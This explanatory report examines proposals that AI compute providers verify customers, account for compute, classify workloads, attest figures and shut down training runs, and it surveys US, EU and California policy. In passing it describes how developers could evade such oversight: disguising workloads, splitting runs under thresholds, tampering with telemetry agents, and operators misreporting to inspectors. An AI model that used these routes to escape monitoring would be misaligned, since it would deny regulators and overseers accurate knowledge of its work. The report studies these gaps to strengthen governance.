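# Oversight capabilities proposed for AI compute providers: feasibility, cost and evasion

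## What are compute providers being asked to be able to do?

A compute provider is a company that runs data centres of AI chips and supplies their computing power to customers or to its own AI teams. Examples include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as more specialised firms such as CoreWeave. Building a leading AI model takes an enormous number of these chips, so researchers and policymakers have proposed that compute providers help supervise AI development. Under these proposals, a provider would know who its largest customers are, keep records of what they rent and measure how much computing they have done. It would also be able to recognise when one of them is training a large model, prove its figures to an outsider and stop a training run.

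Compute providers would give governments a second source of information about AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which later proposals keep returning to, notes that authorities often have to rely on what developers report about themselves. Chips are easier to check than most other things a developer uses. An inspector can find a building full of them and count them, and a supplier can withhold them. None of this works well with an algorithm or a dataset.

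### How a large model gets trained

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts a passage of text, and software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats many times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition counts as one operation (OP, or FLOP for "floating-point operation"). The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute. Rules aimed at large models often use a compute threshold, a number of operations above which the rule applies. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

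Heim and colleagues estimate that performing 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or about a third of their peak speed. This rough estimate is probably high, because the H100's rated peak is about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at the same utilisation some 38,000 chips could do the work in 90 days. On either figure, one chip would need roughly ten thousand years.

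So developers divide the work among many chips. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations; graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the common kinds. A node is one computer, often with eight accelerators, and a cluster is many nodes linked to work on one task. Within a cluster, some chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the model, others pass results from layer to layer, and whole groups of chips train on different data and combine their corrections to the model, all of which requires the chips to communicate constantly.

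*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that Meta wrote to manage communication between GPUs for its Llama 4 models. The largest training jobs use more than 100,000 GPUs working in step. A cluster of that size often needs more than one building, so Meta joined several neighbouring buildings into a single network. The delay between chips in different buildings is about 30 times the delay within a single rack, so engineers keep the most demanding exchanges among chips close together.

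A large training run keeps a great many chips on one fast network busy with a single job for weeks. In inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, the chips send each other smaller messages, and a quick reply matters more than volume. The work spreads over several nodes without the network becoming a bottleneck.

### Why most developers rent, and what the landlord controls

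Large AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to build and have the power capacity of small countries, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Few developers can pay for that themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By its median estimates, OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.2 million.

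By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An oversight scheme that applied only to these five companies would therefore cover most of that capacity.

Not all AI developers rent their computing capacity, though. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use chips that their parent companies own. SpaceX runs data centres for its own AI division and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Heim and colleagues count in-house suppliers as compute providers, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by describing its own use as internal.

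The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May 2026. If a developer could use a whole site of that size for one run, at the efficiency Heim and colleagues assumed, the job that took 60,000 chips three months would take about a week. A provider that looked only at monthly bills might learn of the run after it had ended.

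The provider controls everything underneath the customer's software, including physical security, power, the network and the machines. It decides which nodes each customer gets and can grant or block access through its account system. The customer brings the code and data, which providers do not ordinarily inspect. Most of the technical difficulty in the proposals arises because a provider has nearly complete control over whether a workload (a computing task that a customer runs) can proceed but knows rather little about what the workload is.

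### Four roles and the capabilities behind them

Heim and colleagues sort the proposed duties into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it collects and keeps information about customers and how they use its machines, which helps investigators trace responsibility after an incident. As a verifier, it checks what customers say about who they are and what they are doing. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules. Airlines already similarly keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

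The boundaries between the roles matter in practice. Record keeping is passive, and providers already do much of it to bill accurately, while verification takes active work. Enforcement doesn't have to wait for verification, because a provider might act on information from the police. Reporting to the government is a further step, and Heim and colleagues would often have the provider keep its records to itself until an authority has legal grounds to request them.

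Other proposals ask for much the same things but differ in scope. *Governing Through the Cloud* would focus on the few customers able to build frontier models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "pause button" for AI, goes further. It would have cloud providers log all access and usage against verified identities and refuse unverified customers computing power above a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers inference. The companies that allocate training clusters also serve users' requests, so the same identity checks and record keeping could in principle apply there too.

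The roles depend on several technical capabilities. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider first needs to identify the customer and its ultimate owner and keep a record of both, as banks do in know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Next it needs compute accounting, an estimate of how many operations the customer has used. A total of perhaps 10^26 would set a ceiling on the size of any single training run, but it would not distinguish one very large model from twenty smaller ones, or training from three months of answering users' questions. To tell these cases apart, the provider needs workload classification, which means inferring the kind of task from billing data or routine machine readings.

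A regulator may have no reason to take a provider's word on whether a customer's workload was one run above the threshold. Attestation addresses this by having hardware or software produce a signed statement that an outside party can check, ideally without seeing the customer's code or data. Someone also has to be able to suspend a run that should not continue.

The securer's role adds less to this list, because a provider can protect a model from thieves without learning anything about how its owner trained it. But most attestation schemes rely on security hardware, namely the protected areas that chip makers built into their processors so that customers could keep secrets from the provider.

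### Capability and command

A requirement to build a capability is separate from an order to use it. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires US telephone carriers to build in wiretap capability, but they may activate an interception on their premises only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and one of their own employees must deliberately take part in activating it.

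In AI, the practical ability to intervene and the legal authority to do so can each exist without the other. Providers already close accounts for their own reasons, with no regulator involved, and a legal order is of little use if nobody has worked out how to carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could stop an out-of-control system both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. The obstacles are partly legal and partly physical, since backup generators and batteries can keep a data centre running without the grid. They also argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it, a criticism that applies fairly widely in this field.

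### What would count as working

The value of each of these capabilities depends on the answers to three questions. Does it work on the equipment providers have today, or does it need new chips? How much engineering does it take, how much does it slow computing, and how much trouble does it cause for customers who did nothing wrong? How can someone evade it?

A developer might disguise a training run by changing its pattern of computation, but Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the run down, which is very expensive on a cluster of this size. A detector is still useful if customers can evade it only by doubling their costs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes a sensible standard for protections built into hardware, which is that evasion should cost companies and other non-state actors more than compliance does, and tampering by a government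 should at least leave evidence.

The answers also depend heavily on who is hiding what from whom. For example, a provider might use a simple meter to record how much power each node draws. A cooperative customer won't manipulate the readings, so the main worry is that the provider will misinterpret them.

A tenant that wants to hide its work from the provider cannot tamper with the provider's measurements, and it can do little about the billing records, which show how many machines it rented and for how long. But it can alter the workload so that the measurements resemble those of a different kind of work. It can also split the work into pieces that each stay under the threshold, a practice called compute structuring, after the bank customers who break up deposits to avoid reports. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses disguised workloads with a classifier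 designed to resist evasion.

The hardest case is an operator that wants to deceive an outside inspector, because the measurements that can be trusted for checking on tenants come from the operator itself. An international treaty would have to deal with this situation, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) attempts to address it. The inspector would capture and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving the data centre and keep a short digital fingerprint of it. The operator would later have to show that the workloads it declared account for that traffic.

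Dishonest operators are a problem for domestic regulators as well as for treaties. A regulator faces this problem when the provider and the developer are one firm, as at Google or Meta, and to a lesser degree when they are close commercial partners. Heim and colleagues name OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as examples of such partnerships. They warn that both partners gain from rapid progress and so have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report, though they do not allege that anyone has done so.

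### A scale for feasibility

Ansari also offers a four-step scale for comparing how mature the mechanisms are. He ties the steps to technology readiness levels, a standard nine-point measure that runs from a basic idea to a system in routine use.

| Step | Readiness level | Ansari's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering effort but no fundamental research |
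| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, without working prototypes |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to implementation |

He places billing records and the ability to cut off a customer's access in the top category. Workload classification also belongs there if customers cooperate, but it is only "near-term" if it has to withstand evasion. Attestation is "near-term" in the forms that build on existing commercial products, while versions strong enough to resist a government with physical access to the chips still require R&D. Speculative mechanisms include a cryptographic lock that would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had signed their approval.

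The scale is useful, with some reservations. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The top step is also generous, because a working prototype qualifies, and a prototype may be far from a system that a provider could run across hundreds of thousands of chips. Ratings can also reflect obstacles that aren't technical. Ansari rates KYC checks only "near-term", although he calls them technically straightforward for a single provider and banks make such checks every day. The need for coordination between providers lowers the rating, because a customer turned away by one company can spread its work over several others.

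## What have governments required or proposed?

The most detailed official texts on what compute providers should be able to do are American, but little of what they specify is in force. President Trump revoked the executive order that started the effort, the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have applied it to cloud companies, and California's governor vetoed a state bill that went further than either. The European Union's law includes a compute threshold, but it applies to model developers. The American texts are still useful because their drafters had to settle definitions, deadlines and triggers that research proposals can leave open. Small changes in wording can determine whether a provider could comply using its billing records or would need a way to recognise training.

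### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 set out separate reporting duties for AI developers, owners of large clusters and cloud companies (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers had to report their training plans, security measures, safety test results and who held the finished weights if training a model took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. At the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in three or four days. A rental that small would hardly stand out among a large provider's customers, and the bill would not show that the data were biological. The order avoided this problem by requiring reports from the developer, who knows what data the model is trained on.

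Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them, for example through a third machine. The networking condition distinguishes a cluster that could train one large model from a collection of unrelated servers. An owner can report all of this from an inventory and a wiring plan, without looking at anyone's workload.

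The definition is ambiguous in two ways, though. The order does not specify a numerical precision, and chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. It is also unclear whether a campus like Meta's, with several buildings on one network, would meet the single-data-centre condition.

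These details mattered most for cloud companies. The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. The 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example would pass 10^26 operations in about two months. That run would meet the criteria if the cluster were rated by its 8-bit speed, but not if it were rated by its 16-bit speed, which is only 6 × 10^19 operations per second.

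Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Some accounts wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later and dealt with actions that agencies had already taken under the old order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the full text of Order 14148 and a letter in which Trump confirms the revocation to the Speaker of the House. The list of revoked orders does not include Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which directed Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

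### The proposed rule for cloud companies

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have carried out both orders. It covers US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. That includes small virtual servers and free trials as well as clusters of accelerators, because the identity checks target foreign hackers in general.

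Before opening an account, a provider would have to establish whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners (anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it) is foreign. The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity through documents or other evidence. It would also log the IP address and time of each access, and keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have 30 days to end the relationship.

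These requirements amount to a KYC check with record keeping, and the rule largely lets providers choose how to verify customers. Commerce estimated that complying with the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called KYC requirements costly and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale.

The part on AI training is more novel. It would require a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the precautions protecting the trained weights. A provider could estimate the maximum number of operations from its billing records, but it would usually have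 to ask the customer about the rest of the training plan and the security of the weights.

A provider would have to report only what it had "knowledge" of. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this term covers being aware that something is highly probable as well as actually knowing it, and that wilful blindness can count as evidence of knowledge. So a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs of a training run, but this leaves open whether it would have to look for less obvious ones.

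The rule's four worked examples suggest that Commerce did not expect companies to do much searching for training runs. In one, the customer agrees the model's specifications with the provider in advance. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will spend them on a large model. In the other two, the US company trains the model itself for a foreign customer. In all four, the company learns about the run from the deal or from doing the work, rather than from power readings or network traffic. Commerce also estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which is too little time to investigate a workload.

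Yet the same rule assumes that providers have some means of detecting training. Each provider would describe, in a certification renewed every year, the tools it uses to detect a training run that could produce a covered model. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, false-alarm limit or test for these tools. One provider might describe a questionnaire for new customers and another a classifier that reads telemetry from every node, and the rule gives no basis for preferring the classifier.

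Commerce left the definition of a covered model to later interpretive rules, so the proposed rule has no compute threshold of its own. Its definition of a transaction includes arrangements designed to evade the requirements, which would cover compute structuring, but the rule offers no method for detecting it. The 15-day reporting deadline is workable for a run arranged in advance, because the 15 days begin when the parties sign the agreement. But if a provider discovered an undeclared run on a site as large as Meta's Prometheus, the run could be over before the report was due.

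The compliance checks mostly concern identity. Commerce could demand a provider's written identification programme within ten days, assess its compliance every year and request an audit of its procedures. A provider filing a training report would certify that it was true, and Commerce could ask follow-up questions. Civil penalties could reach twice the value of the transaction. But the rule contains no procedure for independently checking the number of operations. The "attestation" in the rule is a company's own signed statement that its identification programme meets the standards, and it involves no hardware verification.

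The Commerce Secretary could also bar or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons or by customers in particular countries. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply after a formal determination. This could exclude a hostile customer but would be far too slow to interrupt a training run.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, still lists the rule as "processing consultation". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), from AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* does not include it among the main actions planned for fiscal year 2026. The rule seems to have stalled without being formally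 withdrawn. If Commerce revives it, the identity checks seem more likely to return than the training reports, because the order that called for the checks was not among those Trump revoked in January 2025.

### SB 1047 and the power to shut down a customer

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Most of the bill concerned developers, but section 22604, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster. The bill took its speed and networking thresholds from Executive Order 14110 but dropped its requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. A campus like Meta's would therefore count as a single cluster if the links between its buildings were fast enough.

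An operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model". A new model would be covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For further training of an existing covered model, the threshold would be lower, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

This trigger is much more practical for a provider than the federal rule's, because it depends on how much compute the customer uses rather than what the customer does with it. A company that rented 60,000 H100s for three months purely to answer users' questions would still have to identify itself. The bill's weakness is that it gives no period over which to add up a customer's usage. At 34% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about eleven months to perform 10^26 operations. A customer renting that many would reach the trigger within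 a year if the provider kept a running total, but never if the provider counted each monthly contract separately.

Once the duties applied, the operator would have to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have to validate the information and repeat the assessment each time the customer returned for a similar amount of computing. It would also have to retain the internet addresses and times of access, keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. These duties covered American customers as well as foreign ones. But the bill did not explain how an operator should assess a customer's intentions. An operator could plausibly have complied by asking the customer, which would do little to detect customers who lied.

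SB 1047's most demanding technical requirement was that operators "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models, which covered inference as well as training. Neither the executive order nor the federal rule required a provider to be able to stop a running workload. A California Assembly committee analysis listed the shutdown requirement under "know your customer" requirements, although it goes well beyond identifying customers.

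Like the US wiretapping law for telephone carriers, the bill required a capability without ordering anyone to use it, but it gave little detail, unlike that law, about how the capability should work. It did not put a time limit on "promptly", require a test or mention saving a checkpoint before the machines stopped. Developers, who had their own shutdown duty, would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill placed no such requirement on cluster operators, although a shutdown by the operator could disrupt a hospital that depended on a model as much as a shutdown by the developer.

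Enforcement against operators was also weak. The bill required annual independent audits only of developers. The Attorney General could ask an operator for records and sue it, but the civil penalty was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. If the computing for a training run cost $100 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.05% of that. An operator worried about losing such a customer might well accept the penalty as a minor expense, though a court order to comply would be harder to ignore.

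California enacted SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in 2025, under a title that refers to "large developers" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not include SB 1047's proposed duties for cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates large developers.

### The European Union's threshold for developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The 38,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would reach the European threshold in nine days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

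The "provider" that has these duties under the Act is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The threshold places no duties on a cloud company that only rents out the machines. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to plan and reserve computing power before a large training run.

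This part of the EU AI Act relies on compute accounting by developers, who must document the operations used in training by methods on which the Commission has issued guidance. That is reasonable for honest developers, and it spares cloud companies the job of working out what their customers are doing. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that nobody has notified it of, but only once it learns that the model exists. The Act does not give it routine access to cloud companies' records, the independent source of information that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

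### The turn to export controls

Since 2025, American policy on compute providers has focused mainly on China's access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and imposed conditions on operators of large data centres abroad. Commerce has since stopped enforcing it and plans to rescind it formally and replace it with a simpler framework. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had also withdrawn a later draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country.

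The bureau's guidance of May 2025 deals more directly with cloud services. It warns that companies may need a licence to supply or support advanced chips if they know that a cloud company will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers models trained for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau also published warning signs and suggested checks for companies dealing with unfamiliar customers and data centres.

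To apply this guidance, a company has to know where its customer is headquartered, which falls under KYC checks. It also has to know what the finished model is for. Telemetry cannot reveal that, because training a model for military intelligence may produce the same telemetry as training one for customer service. As with the 2024 proposal, the duty depends on what the company knows, and there is no technical standard for how it should find out.

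Renting raises a further difficulty because export controls were developed for goods that cross borders. A Chinese company can use a restricted chip in another country over the internet without taking possession of it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would allow Commerce to control this access as it controls shipments. The bill does not prescribe monitoring technology, but if Commerce used this power to require licences, providers would need to know who ultimately controls each remote customer and which chips that customer can use.

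Members of Congress still described the gap as open in June 2026, when Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to come forward. That could help if providers already notice suspicious customers but don't report them for fear of legal trouble, but the bill would not require providers to look for misuse.

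| Text | Capability demanded of compute providers | Status | Does the text say how to check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Inventory of large clusters; through later regulations, identity checks by foreign resellers and reports of foreign customers' large training runs | Revoked January 2025 | No checking procedure in section 4.2 |
| Commerce's proposed cloud rule (2024) | KYC checks, access logs, reports of known training runs with an operation estimate, a description of detection tools | Proposed; no final rule | Yes for identity checks, through inspections and audits; no independent check of operation counts |
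| California SB 1047 (2024) | KYC checks, assessment of the customer's intent, seven-year records, ability to shut down a customer's resources | Vetoed September 2024 | Partly: records on request; no audit of operators or shutdown test |
| EU AI Act (2024) | None from the 10^25 threshold; the developer does the compute accounting | In force | Yes, for developers: document requests and model evaluations |
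| Commerce's export guidance (May 2025) | Knowledge of a customer's headquarters and the model's intended use | Issued as guidance | Warning signs and suggested checks only |
| Remote Access Security Act | None directly; licensing rules would require knowing who has remote access to which chips | Passed by the House, January 2026 | No technical method; left to Commerce |
| Cloud Security Act | None; permits voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced June 2026 | Not applicable, since reporting is voluntary |

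## What can a provider see of its customers' work?

Several of these proposals depend on what a provider knows about its customers. How much it can know depends on the data it holds and how the customer rents the machines. Heim and colleagues sort the data into five layers: customer details, billing records, readings from the cluster, readings from individual nodes, and the customer's own code and data. The layers later in this list reveal more about the work, but a provider is less likely to have data from them.

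The evidence behind this scheme is fairly thin. Heim and colleagues relied on privacy policies and other public documents from six providers (Amazon, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google, Lambda Labs and Microsoft) and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Chip makers have since published more about their monitoring tools, but their manuals describe what a provider could collect, which may be more than it actually collects.

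### The five layers of data

Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card numbers, IP addresses, device identifiers and times of access, though customers can fake many of these details.

Every provider has billing records of the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The bill for the customer with 60,000 H100s for 90 days would show about 130 million chip-hours. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and some charge for it, but neither the bills nor the metering shows what the chips were doing.

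Providers collect cluster readings, which cover power consumption and the traffic between nodes, to keep their service running. A customer can distort these readings only by altering its workload. Even when a customer hides nothing, power is an imperfect measure of computation, because it rises considerably when an idle machine starts work but does not increase in proportion to the number of operations.

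Node readings show how busy each accelerator's cores are and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues were least certain about this layer. Some providers collected these readings, and others could have done so with existing tools. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a newer example, Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each enrolled machine records what the machine is and then repeatedly sends readings from its GPUs. Altering the workload would distort these readings too, but a customer who controls the machine's software could instead interfere with the program that takes them, with almost no loss of speed.

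The last layer is the code, the training data and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers in the model. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot inspect or keep any of this. A customer could describe its code and data to the provider, but the provider could not check the description. This is a serious gap for rules such as Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, because only the code, data and hyperparameters would directly show whether that threshold applied to a model.

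### How the rental arrangement changes the view

A provider can take readings at several points. Software running on the machine can read the counters inside each accelerator. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection, which works whatever the customer has installed on the main machine. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how to collect power and performance readings through this controller on systems from the H100 to the GB300. Outside the server, network switches can record traffic and power equipment can record consumption. NVIDIA lists separate measurements for power shelves, cooling units, GPUs and management controllers in its GB200 systems.

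Customer details and billing records survive in every arrangement, but the other readings do not.

| Arrangement | Software on the machine | Management controller | Network switches | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual machine with direct GPU access | Limited without the customer's cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bare-metal server | Only with the customer's cooperation | Yes, if the customer cannot tamper with it | Yes | Yes |
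| Lease of an entire site | Only with the tenant's cooperation | Only if the landlord runs the servers | Only if the landlord runs the network | Yes, for the site or its larger sections |
| Confidential computing, added to a rented machine | GPU readings may be off | Depends on the settings | Yes, but not the contents of encrypted traffic | Yes |

In a managed service, such as Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's SageMaker, the provider supplies the software that launches and scales a training job, which gives it the best opportunity to see what the job is. However, *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors at Microsoft, says that providers lack the workload details they would need to schedule jobs well and recover from faults. It proposes new interfaces through which customers would share some of those details.

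Providers that rent out GPUs through virtual machines often have a limited view of how the GPUs are used. The provider runs a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones. But GPU customers want full speed, so providers commonly use "passthrough", which gives the virtual machine direct access to the physical GPU. *MaLV-OS* (2025) describes this as the most common technique in public clouds, and *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) names Google Cloud as a user of it. The software that controls the GPU then runs inside the customer's virtual machine, where the provider has promised not to look. Some measurements may still be available to the hypervisor. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* shows that the share of compute units a process occupies is readable both from the hypervisor and on a bare-metal machine, while the moment-to-moment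 activity of the GPU cores is readable on a bare-metal machine but not from the hypervisor.

With a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole machine and controls all the software on it. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by a semiconductor research firm, CoreWeave rents its machines this way because nearly all of its customers use whole machines anyway. Its competitors Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines even though they don't split up their GPU machines either.

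*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier AI laboratories rent bare-metal clusters and generally allow the operator only read-only access. (A "neocloud" is a company that specialises in renting out GPUs.) So the customers that oversight proposals focus on most are also among those best able to limit what a provider sees, which makes this arrangement more important than its share of customers suggests. Read-only access could be enough for monitoring, but the customer decides what the provider may read. Practice also varies. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider's own key gave it full control of every node.

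A provider could instead use the management controller, which doesn't require the customer to install anything. But its readings are only reliable if customers cannot reach it, and Nanos and colleagues found that some providers had left their controller networks open to customers. They found a similar weakness in BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processor and operating system. Providers use these cards to keep customers' traffic apart, so they would be a natural place to measure it. But in the default mode, anyone who controls the server can also reach the card, and changes to the card survive when the provider wipes the server for its next customer. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this weakness and found at least one exposed machine. A separate switch or power meter is harder for a customer to interfere with.

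When a developer leases an entire site, how much the landlord can see depends on who owns the equipment. If the landlord supplies and runs the servers, the arrangement resembles a very large bare-metal rental. If the tenant brings its own servers and network, the landlord may see little beyond electricity and cooling use. The tenant is then effectively its own compute provider, so a regulator would have to ask it for records of its computing.

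Confidential computing deliberately hides more from the provider. The workload runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the chip whose contents the provider cannot read. NVIDIA has said that telemetry should be disabled in such sensitive uses, so a provider would lose the GPU readings that many detectors need. It could still measure power consumption and the size and timing of network messages. TEEs also support attestation, so a customer could in principle provide proof about its workload in place of the lost readings, but only if it chose to or a rule required it.

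### How much can a provider learn from traffic alone?

Switch traffic is a useful test of what a provider can see, because it remains visible in most of these arrangements and the provider can record it without touching the customer's machines. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud has used since October 2024 on a platform for training language models. The engineers wanted to find out why training jobs were running slowly, but customers, for privacy reasons, would not disclose how many machines each job used or how they had divided the work. The engineers reconstructed both from records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much.

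The method relies on the regularity of training. GPUs communicate only with other GPUs in the same job, so the system first groups all the GPUs linked by a chain of messages. Traffic within a server never reaches the switches, so one job can look like several. The system therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

The system then distinguishes two kinds of message within each job. Chips that pass results from one layer of the model to the next send small messages of uniform size. Chips that combine their corrections to the model send much more data, in messages of varying size, at the end of every training step. A step ends when its burst of larger messages ends, so the system can use these bursts to rebuild a timeline of the whole job.

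On an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the system identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic, and the users confirmed them. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every communicating pair correctly. Its reconstructed timeline for another job of that size was within 0.3% of the timeline recorded by software on the machines. The system adds almost no load, whereas one monitoring tool that runs alongside the customer's code slows some jobs by 5%.

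This is probably the best evidence that a provider can learn a lot about its customers' work without entering their machines, because it comes from a working commercial platform. It is weaker evidence about oversight, since the platform was built for training and the system did not have to distinguish training from other work. The internal users in the tests also had no reason to disguise anything.

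### The promises not to look

Providers could learn much more by reading their customers' code and data, but they have promised not to. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) reviews the commitments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three offer encryption for stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold the keys, in which case the provider cannot read the files.

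An ordinary chip has to decrypt stored data before working on it, so encrypting the stored data does not protect it during processing. Confidential computing does, and all three companies offer it. Amazon's version, for example, gives Amazon staff only a limited set of maintenance commands, none of which can access customer data. Without confidential computing, the protection of data in use depends more on the provider's access controls and promises.

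The contracts differ somewhat. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it does not build backdoors or give governments its encryption keys. Google's terms are less explicit, allowing it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services, but also requiring it to maintain its security measures. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of models that customers train on their machines.

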